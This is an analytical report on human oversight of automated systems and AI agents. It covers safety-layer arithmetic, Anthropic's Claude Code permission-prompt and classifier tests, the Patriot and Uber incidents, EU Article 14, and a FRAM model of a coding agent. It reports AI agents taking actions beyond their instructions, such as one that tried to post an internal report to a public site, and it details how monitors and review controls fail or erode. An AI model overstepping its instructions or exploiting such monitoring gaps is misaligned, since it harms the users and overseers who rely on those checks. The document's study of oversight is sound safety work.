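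GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* adds that a layer must be specific to the hazard. In its example, a controller normally closes a valve when the liquid in a vessel gets too low, and a separate alarm warns an operator if the controller fails. The alarm measures the liquid level, has its own connections and hardware, can be routinely inspected and is available at least 90% of the time. Availability is a weak test of the operator, who can be at the desk all day and still miss an alarm. Guidance from The Petro Solutions is stricter and requires the person's response to be effective 90% of the time.

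"A person reviews its output" and "the nurse supervises the AI" are too vague to count as specific. On the ward, "the nurse looks at the patient before pausing the pump" is specific because it identifies an error (a false breathing alert), the evidence that would expose it and the action to take. Sometimes there is no review at all. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

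To be effective, a human overseer must be able to detect an error, have time to respond and have the authority to act. People's ability to detect errors varies greatly with the task. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores because they had heard the call themselves, while a biased AI made clinicians in Jabbour's study 11 percentage points less accurate. Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, requires plants to demonstrate that a human response is "fast enough". Someone overseeing a fast AI agent may fail to meet this requirement even with perfect judgement.

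Independence is the hardest criterion to meet. Under AIChE's definition, the triggering event must not impair the protection layer. When an AI gives wrong advice, that advice is the triggering event, and reading it can bias the reviewer toward accepting it. This automation bias is an impairment that the definition rules out. A reviewer can avoid it only by having and using separate evidence.

A log of approvals shows that someone approved each action, but not whether they would have stopped a dangerous one. To find that out, an organisation has to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them, or trace the errors that got through.

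### Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions. Before making this mode the default, Anthropic planted errors in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also tested its classifier on the same commands.

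The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low total, because even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. It may not explain the decline either. Each tester saw only one such command, so the decline is a comparison between different people, and those who had already got through 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start. The experiment doesn't show whether testers failed to read the commands or read them without recognising the danger. Fewer prompts might help with the first problem, but the second would need clearer ones.

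The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command threatened nothing they cared about. A developer protecting a real customer database might check commands more closely. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also makes the product and was about to change its default in the direction the results support.

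A reviewer who refused everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands, so the number of safe commands blocked matters too. Anthropic does not report that number for this experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. An attentive user would have known that they had not. Anthropic concedes that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards.

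Data from real work show the same pattern as the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence about the effect of review, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't make people behave safely, but points out that the classifier still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about a different danger, malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

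### The barrier arithmetic

The results convert directly into LOPA's terms:

risk reduction factor = dangerous commands ÷ dangerous commands that get through

| Barrier | Stopped | Got through | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 143 | 910 | 1.16 |
| Classifier alone | 937 | 116 | 9.1 |
| Both, if they failed independently | 953 | 100 | 10.5 |
| Both, using the actual overlap | 943 | 110 | 9.6 |

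A factor of 1.16 barely counts as a barrier. The factor would be about 1.2 early in a session and 1.05 after 50 prompts. The classifier does far better but still falls just short of the 90% that a human layer would need in a chemical plant.

The last two rows differ because testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, testers stopped six, or 5%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Some of the commands probably resembled harmless ones, so both missed them. On THERP's scale of dependence between checkers, the result is slightly worse than "high". An analyst who gave each barrier the customary factor of 10 would claim a combined factor of 100, about ten times too much.

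The combined figures were calculated rather than measured, because the testers and the classifier worked separately. People who knew that software had already checked a command might look at it even less carefully. The factor of 1.16 also gives every dangerous command equal weight, so it would understate the value of a person who caught only the few most harmful ones.

### Reviewing plans instead of commands

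In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. This suggests that people should review plans. Plans come up far less often than permission prompts, and they describe the work in terms of the user's goal, which the user can identify better than any classifier can. Someone who asked an agent to clean up a project's old branches can see from a plan that the agent would delete shared branches as well as local ones.

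But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they detected a danger. Most individual commands also deserve approval, so a rejection rate of 3% could be about right. The evidence that people approved commands they should have stopped came from the planted commands. A similar experiment with plans would insert a dangerous step and count how many users noticed it.

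A plan also can't include an action that the agent thinks of later. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to put the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked it. It therefore makes sense for people to approve the plan and the few irreversible steps, and for software to check everything else. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems. Keeping these reviews rare should help people take them seriously, but the testers' poor performance early in their sessions suggests this won't be enough. The approval prompt should also explain what the command will destroy or expose.

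### Oversight in name only: the Patriot incidents

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. People were in a position to prevent both shootdowns.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified the descending aircraft as a missile heading for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had the authority to wait, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But they had almost no independent evidence. The Tornado's transponder, which identifies friendly aircraft, had a fault. The battery lacked the codes for another identification mode, and its communications equipment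 was still on its way from the United States. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, in accordance with their rules of engagement.

A Patriot in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it, so commanders then added a human barrier by having units keep their launchers on standby until someone had taken a second look. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who studied both incidents, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to "bring your launchers to ready". The officer wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley writes that the officer either didn't know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do.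 The new barrier worked only if the officer knew which mode the units were in, so it could not protect against mode confusion.

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in that campaign, two of them friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that earlier tests had shown that the system tended to misclassify targets, but this was never included in operator training. Crews practised routines instead of learning when to doubt the machine. Official policy required "positive human control", but no one had clearly defined it, and Hawley found that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, similarly describes the oversight as "nominal rather than substantive".

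Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had an earlier view to defend. But the British inquiry, which investigated only the Tornado, also listed crew training and firing doctrine among the causes.

After the second incident, the Air Force took over the authority to approve every Patriot launch. This gave people real control, but a ballistic missile can arrive before they approve the launch. The added protection against friendly fire therefore weakened the system's defence against missiles.

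### What Article 14 requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

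- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a match between a face in a crowd and a database entry, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

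Article 14 covers authority well, and the two-person rule comes close to requiring an independent layer, although the same blurred photograph could mislead both people. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since teaching Skitka's students about such errors did not reduce their omission errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) acknowledges that defining when oversight is effective remains difficult.

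Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By that update, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

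### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green finds little evidence that people can do what any of these policies expect. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

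Green's second claim is that oversight rules make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that it would have been the same without the tool. Green objects that such a tool is useful only if it can change decisions, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so. Because the judge had discretion, the court could avoid deciding whether COMPAS met that standard.

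A modest increase in an algorithm's use can cancel the benefit of a weak barrier. Suppose a reviewer reduces an algorithm's harmful decisions by a factor of 1.16, and this reassures the agency enough to use the algorithm on 20% more cases. The agency will then cause about 3% more harm than if it had used the algorithm on the original cases with no reviewer. Green cites court rulings and official statements as evidence that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have rejected, but does not measure how often this happens.

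Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using the algorithm. Green accepts that better design may improve human oversight, for instance by having people make a preliminary decision, but doubts that design or training can fully solve the problem.

Process engineers are more optimistic about crediting human responses. Process Improvement Institute (2026) attributes some organisations' reluctance to do so to prejudice, and notes that two standard industry books on protection layers allow such credit under set criteria. The Petro Solutions likewise considers refusing credit too conservative when the conditions are well defined. The argument is convincing for an operator who hears a low-level alarm, knows what it means and has practised the response. It is less convincing for a judge using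 a risk score, who has no agreed correct answer and may never learn whether the decision was right.

Hawley is closer to Green, and considers it largely unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Despite the Patriot incidents, Hawley does not oppose highly automated air defence, as long as users accept that the system can be wrong, build up trust through experience and train on difficult cases instead of rote drills. The Swedish breast-screening trial is more encouraging, since radiologists and AI together found more cancers than radiologists alone. The process engineers' argument and the Swedish trial weaken Green's first claim, because they show that some people in some arrangements do provide useful oversight. They don't answer the second, because a rule that requires no evidence gives the same legal cover whether the oversight is good or bad.

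### Evidence for crediting a human barrier

Stein suggests asking of any review process, "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" In a 2011 paper, the Process Improvement Institute accepts two kinds of evidence for a human response, drills and records of how people responded to real alarms. It also expects plants to repeat the validation. The equivalent of a drill for AI is to plant an error and see whether anyone catches it.

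Testers do not need to plant many errors. If reviewers catch 29 out of 29, an organisation can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors like these, which would justify a factor of 10. If they miss one, they need to catch 45 out of 46 for the same confidence. But a person who backs up another safeguard has to catch the errors that safeguard misses. If a classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands, testers would need about 260 dangerous commands to find 29 that reach the person.

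The tests also have to match normal working conditions. Planted errors should appear both early and late in a shift, among enough correct output that reviewers don't come to expect them, and reviewers should have their usual amount of time. Testers should also count how often reviewers reject correct output. AIChE's criteria include management of change, so a new model, interface or workload should prompt a new test.

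A reviewer who fails may still be worth keeping, but the safety analysis should use the measured risk reduction factor. If that factor is 1.16, designers have to get the rest of the reduction from other measures, such as denying the agent access to the production database.

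## Blame placed on the human overseer: the moral crumple zone

A reviewer who stops few of an AI's errors may still take most of the blame when one gets through. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly attribute an accident to someone who had limited control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system's failure, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the operator.

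The argument is that designers, managers, regulators and machines share control over a complex system, but the person nearest the controls keeps formal responsibility for it and gets the blame after an accident because their actions are the easiest to see. US aviation rules, for example, have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even as autopilots have taken over most of the flying.

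### The cases behind the concept

Elish's first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also put up with a recurring blockage for weeks instead of shutting down the reactor. A presidential commission described such systemic problems but still concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

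The second case is the crash of Air France 447. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If an accident then arises from how the pilot and autopilot interact, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. Airbus had also begun replacing the type of speed probe that iced up, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

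Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its display indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. Operators are therefore more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they could see that something was wrong.

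These cases show that the pattern occurs, but not how often. Elish studied press coverage and public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

### Responsibility gaps and negligence

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in 2004, the "responsibility gap". If a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it may be unfair to hold any of them responsible. In a moral crumple zone, by contrast, someone is held responsible for more than their share. A responsibility gap can lead to a moral crumple zone, because if nobody can say which of many programmers and managers caused a failure, the public may blame the operator.

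A moral crumple zone also differs from ordinary negligence, which is failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. A negligent operator may deserve some blame and still absorb blame that others deserve.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

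| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
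| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

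Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not signal when the delay began. Once it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. By then braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert, with the car less than four metres from Herzberg.

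The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car's emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

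The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

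Uber had put two people in each test car until about five months before the crash, when it gave both jobs to one person. It banned phone use and had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager.

The legal consequences differed for Uber and the operator. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and in March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

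The NTSB named the safety operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame. It also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which, if correct, means Uber could have foreseen it.

The case fits Elish's concept only in part. The operator had a clear view and enough time to react, so her control was less limited than the concept assumes. But she didn't choose the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system or the removal of her colleague, and she was the only person convicted.

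### The Florida verdict against Tesla

A jury divided the blame differently after another crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

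In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports compensatory damages of $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of this $129 million is about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three states asked the appeals court in July to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

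The plaintiffs argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, monitored their attention with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla, replies in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the safety features. The Chamber also argues that drivers already knew they had to pay attention. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, counters that McGee trusted Autopilot to prevent a crash because of how Tesla had marketed it. A jury can accept that a driver was reckless and still hold the manufacturer partly responsible for failing to guard against predictable recklessness.

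The verdict shows that the nearest person doesn't have to take all the blame, although McGee still received two-thirds of it. Reaching that verdict took more than six years and a costly lawsuit. McGee admitted that he had been distracted, but evidence about the car was harder to obtain. According to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs didn't exist. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million. If it had accepted, no jury would have assigned it any fault.

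### How people divide blame in experiments

Researchers have tested these judgements by describing invented accidents and changing one detail at a time. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described a fatal crash in a car with a main driver and a backup, either of which could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a person and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. The second result supports Elish's argument and resembles the Tempe case, but the first does not support her argument, because participants did not blame a person simply for being there.

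By contrast, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found in two studies that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, even though some of the situations could be harder for the automated car. But participants were comparing a machine with a human driver, not dividing blame between a machine and its overseer.

Medical experiments come closer to that problem. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, and 73% did when an AI had flagged the bleed. When the AI had also missed it, 50% sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the 56% without AI. Telling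 participants how often such flags were false reduced the 73% who sided with the patient to 49%. A hospital defending a nurse who dismissed a true alert should therefore explain how often such alerts are false.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 US adults judge a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. Participants held the doctor less liable for accepting an AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting an AI's advice to give unusual care did not protect the doctor in the same way. Doctors who expect such judgements have a reason to follow an AI's advice even when they doubt it.

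People in these experiments learn all the relevant facts at once. Within days of the Tempe crash, the public saw video of the operator looking down, but the NTSB did not publish its full account of Uber's supervision until the following year. The experiments may therefore understate how much blame an operator receives at first.

### When the operator is at fault

Some operators do cause accidents, and calling them moral crumple zones could excuse them. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver in Texas pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot, before the car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. It would be hard to blame Autopilot for that acceleration, although investigators would still need to know why the driver pressed the pedal. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines can't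 answer to society in the same way. The objection is to inquiries that examine only the operator and not the people who designed the job.

Accountability can also make people more careful. In Skitka's experiments, people who had to answer for their overall performance made fewer errors with an automated aid. Their task was short, though, whereas Uber's operators had to watch a car drive itself for hours. Uber could already dismiss operators for using a phone, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 doing so, dismissed nine and retrained the others. A threat of dismissal is weak if supervisors seldom check. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. This holds operators accountable early enough to prevent an accident.

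Holding companies liable has drawbacks too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that large awards will discourage manufacturers from adding new safety technology. That could happen, especially if adding one feature exposes a company to claims that it should have added several more. But punishing operators doesn't fix a design. Uber restored the Volvo's emergency braking, removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in the car, changes no operator could have made.

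Calling blame "misattributed" implies that there is a correct way to divide it, but Elish doesn't say how to calculate that division. Another jury might have split the fault in Key Largo equally. Hazard analysts can avoid this problem because they don't have to decide who deserves blame.

### Checking duties against means

Before an accident, an analyst can list every duty the design assigns to a person and check whether that person has the information, time and authority to carry it out. The table applies this check to the Uber test programme.

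| Duty | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator watches the road | Clear view | Up to 4.5 hours between required breaks | Can look wherever necessary |
| Operator takes over in an emergency | No signal when the software suppresses braking | Two to four seconds in this crash if already watching, 0.2 if waiting for the alert | Can brake or steer at any moment |
| Operator records unusual events on the tablet | Sees the event and the screen | Has to look away from the road | Can wait until it is safe |
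| Supervisor enforces the phone ban | Has video of every operator | Sets aside little time to watch it | Can retrain or dismiss |

The operator had adequate authority throughout, which helps explain why blaming her seemed natural, but she lacked sufficient information and time. The first duty also shows that checking authority, information and time is not enough, because few people can stay alert for 4.5 hours when almost nothing requires them to act. The analyst also has to ask whether an ordinary person could keep performing the duty for a whole shift.

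When an overseer lacks something needed to carry out a duty, the organisation can supply it, give the duty to someone who has it, or stop relying on the duty. For example, Uber could have sounded the alert when the braking delay began, or let the Volvo's system brake. A hospital that expects a nurse to correct an AI's opioid dosing would have to show the nurse each dose change, leave time to check the patient, and let the nurse stop the pump without a doctor's permission.

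The list of unsafe control actions should include those of managers as well as operators. In STPA, a company is a controller above its operators, so "supervisors do not review the video while operators are using their phones" is an unsafe control action. The analyst should also record who approved the removal of each safeguard and why. If the car hits someone, investigators will then have a record of that decision as well as the video of the person in the driver's seat.

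## Resilience engineering and the functional resonance analysis method

Resilience engineering, a branch of safety research, studies successful work as well as accidents, because its proponents think that success and failure come from the same behaviour. For example, Uber's supervisors rarely watched the recordings of their operators, and on most drives nobody was hurt. Investigators usually examine habits like this only after an accident.

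Hollnagel (2018) argues in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* that instructions never cover every condition people meet at work. Staff, time and information also run short, so people adjust what they do, and the same shortages make their adjustments approximate. These adjustments are usually close enough, but occasionally one ends badly. For example, a nurse may put off recording one patient's readings to answer another patient's alert. This keeps the ward running, and the nurse will do the same when the delayed readings turn out to matter.

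"Work as imagined" is the job as managers, designers and procedures describe it, while "work as done" is what people actually do. For example, a hospital may count a second nurse's check of each medicine as a safeguard. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* cites a study by Schutijser and colleagues in which time pressure, interruptions and a lack of resources led staff to skip such checks or do them superficially.

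AI designers can also build for work as imagined. *The anatomy of clinical decision making* draws on 27 months of fieldwork in an intensive care unit that introduced a decision-support tool. The tool's designers had assumed that one doctor decides, at one moment, whether a patient can leave the unit. In practice, several people worked towards the decision over a long period. A tool built to advise one doctor at one moment may advise the wrong person, or give its advice after the others have largely made the decision.

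*Daily work variability in falls prevention of hospitalized patients* defines resilience as a system's ability to adapt before, during or after a disturbance so that it can keep operating. Researchers usually divide it into four abilities: responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating. A resilient ward can treat a patient whose breathing fails, notice when false alerts become more common, learn from uneventful nights as well as bad ones, and prepare for next month's software update.

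### Building a FRAM model

Resilience engineers often use Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to describe work as done. Its development began around 2000. According to Patriarca (2020), the "A" stood for "accident" and the "M" for "model" in the first description, from 2004. Hollnagel now recommends FRAM for any activity, including one that has never gone wrong.

Analysts begin by naming the functions, meaning what someone or something must do to reach the goal. Hollnagel suggests starting with four to six and writing each as a verb phrase, such as "to check the patient". The best source is the people who do the work, preferably interviewed where they do it. Asking about routine, such as what happens when the ward is short of staff, reveals habits that people might hide if asked about mistakes.

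The analysts then describe each function by up to six aspects. The table shows these aspects for a nurse's check of a patient after a breathing alert.

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | The alert |
| Output | The result | A decision to pause the pump or leave it running |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function can start | Another nurse is covering any patient who can't be left alone |
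| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | The nurse's time, a working oxygen sensor |
| Control | What guides or limits how it is done | The ward's rules for patients on opioids |
| Time | When it must happen, or how long it may take | Within five minutes of the alert |

An input starts the function, whereas a precondition only allows it to start. For example, the nurse may need a colleague free to cover before going to the bedside, but the colleague's availability doesn't prompt the nurse to go. Analysts can leave out aspects that don't matter, but a model with only inputs and outputs is an ordinary flow chart.

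Every aspect has to come from another function. The alert is the output of the software, and the ward's rules are the output of whoever writes them. These links are called couplings, and tracing them reveals functions that the analysts forgot. To keep the model from growing indefinitely, analysts treat some functions as background, assuming that their output stays constant during the activity. The rules won't change during a night shift, so writing them can be a background function unless the analysts want to know how the rules change over a year.

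Next, the analysts describe how each output normally varies. It may come too early, on time, too late or not at all. It may be precise, acceptable (usable with some adjustment) or imprecise. The next person has to spend time checking or interpreting an imprecise output. Hollnagel starts by assuming that machines vary little, people vary quickly and widely, and organisations change slowly but by large amounts.

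They then take a particular situation and look for ways the variations could combine. Suppose the breathing software depends on a rate that nurses count and type in. On a busy night, they enter it up to 20 minutes late. The software recalculates the risk every 15 minutes, and a nurse may need 10 minutes to finish another task before answering an alert. If a patient has 40 minutes between the first decline and serious harm, any two of these delays leave enough time. All three can total 45 minutes, which is too long, even though nothing has broken and nobody has behaved unusually.

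The delays are also likely to coincide. If late entries and late responses each happened on 10% of shifts, they would occur together on 1% of shifts if they were unrelated, but on 10% if both happened on the busiest tenth. Hollnagel calls such a combination functional resonance, after the way small, well-timed pushes can make a structure swing violently.

The three delays are ordinary causes of the result, although Hollnagel describes resonance as an alternative to cause and effect. The analogy is useful as a reminder to look for combinations of variations that are each too small to count as a failure.

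Finally, the analysts decide what to do about the variation. Hollnagel (2017) lists indicators, barriers and design changes as options. The hospital could connect the software to a breathing sensor, which would remove the longest delay, or track how late the entries are and add staff when the delays grow. It might also encourage helpful variation, such as a nurse's habit of glancing at opioid patients when walking past.

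### Six functions around a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. They reconstructed the company from public documents, mostly published by AI developers, and looked for ways people could lose the ability to limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time. Their model has six functions, several of which include a pull request, a proposed code change that someone has to accept before it takes effect.

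| Function | Who or what performs it | Main outputs | Normal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop software with the agent | Developer | Task instructions, approvals, pull request | Instructions may be vague, and approvals may come without reading |
| Write and run code changes | Agent | Code and an explanation of it | Code ranges from correct to subtly insecure |
| Integrate the changes | Automated tests and a human reviewer | Accepted code | Review ranges from careful to cursory |
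| Monitor the agent | Monitoring software and human analysts | Risk score | It may miss new kinds of behaviour or arrive late |
| Provide computing infrastructure | Platform engineers | Computing power, network access, logging | Assumed stable |
| Set policies and permissions | Safety team, managers and engineers | Permissions, review requirements, alert thresholds | Assumed stable during one task, but not over months |

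Carlucci and colleagues treat integration as the point where most of the variation combines. The reviewer has to use the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and the monitor's risk score to make a single decision to accept or reject.

A reviewer may accept the code before the risk score arrives. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitoring that examines an agent's session after it ends, and OpenAI has reported a delay of about 30 minutes. A late score can still help reviewers find a bad change, but it cannot stop them from accepting it in the first place.

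### Four patterns of weakening control

One pattern begins with the policies, because they affect the developer, the agent, the reviewer and the monitor at once. Over several months, managers grant exceptions to the permissions, staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the number of pull requests grows while the review requirements stay the same. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as the need to work faster, and they all weaken the controls.

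Small changes of this kind can add up quickly. Suppose three independent checks each catch 90% of dangerous changes. One in 1,000 then gets past all three. If each check slips to 80%, eight in 1,000 get through. No single check looks much worse, but eight times as many dangerous changes reach the company's code.

Installing a new version of the agent can immediately create the same gap, because the monitoring thresholds were set for the old version. Users' beliefs also go out of date after an update, but the automated safeguards will not react to odd behavior the way a suspicious user might.

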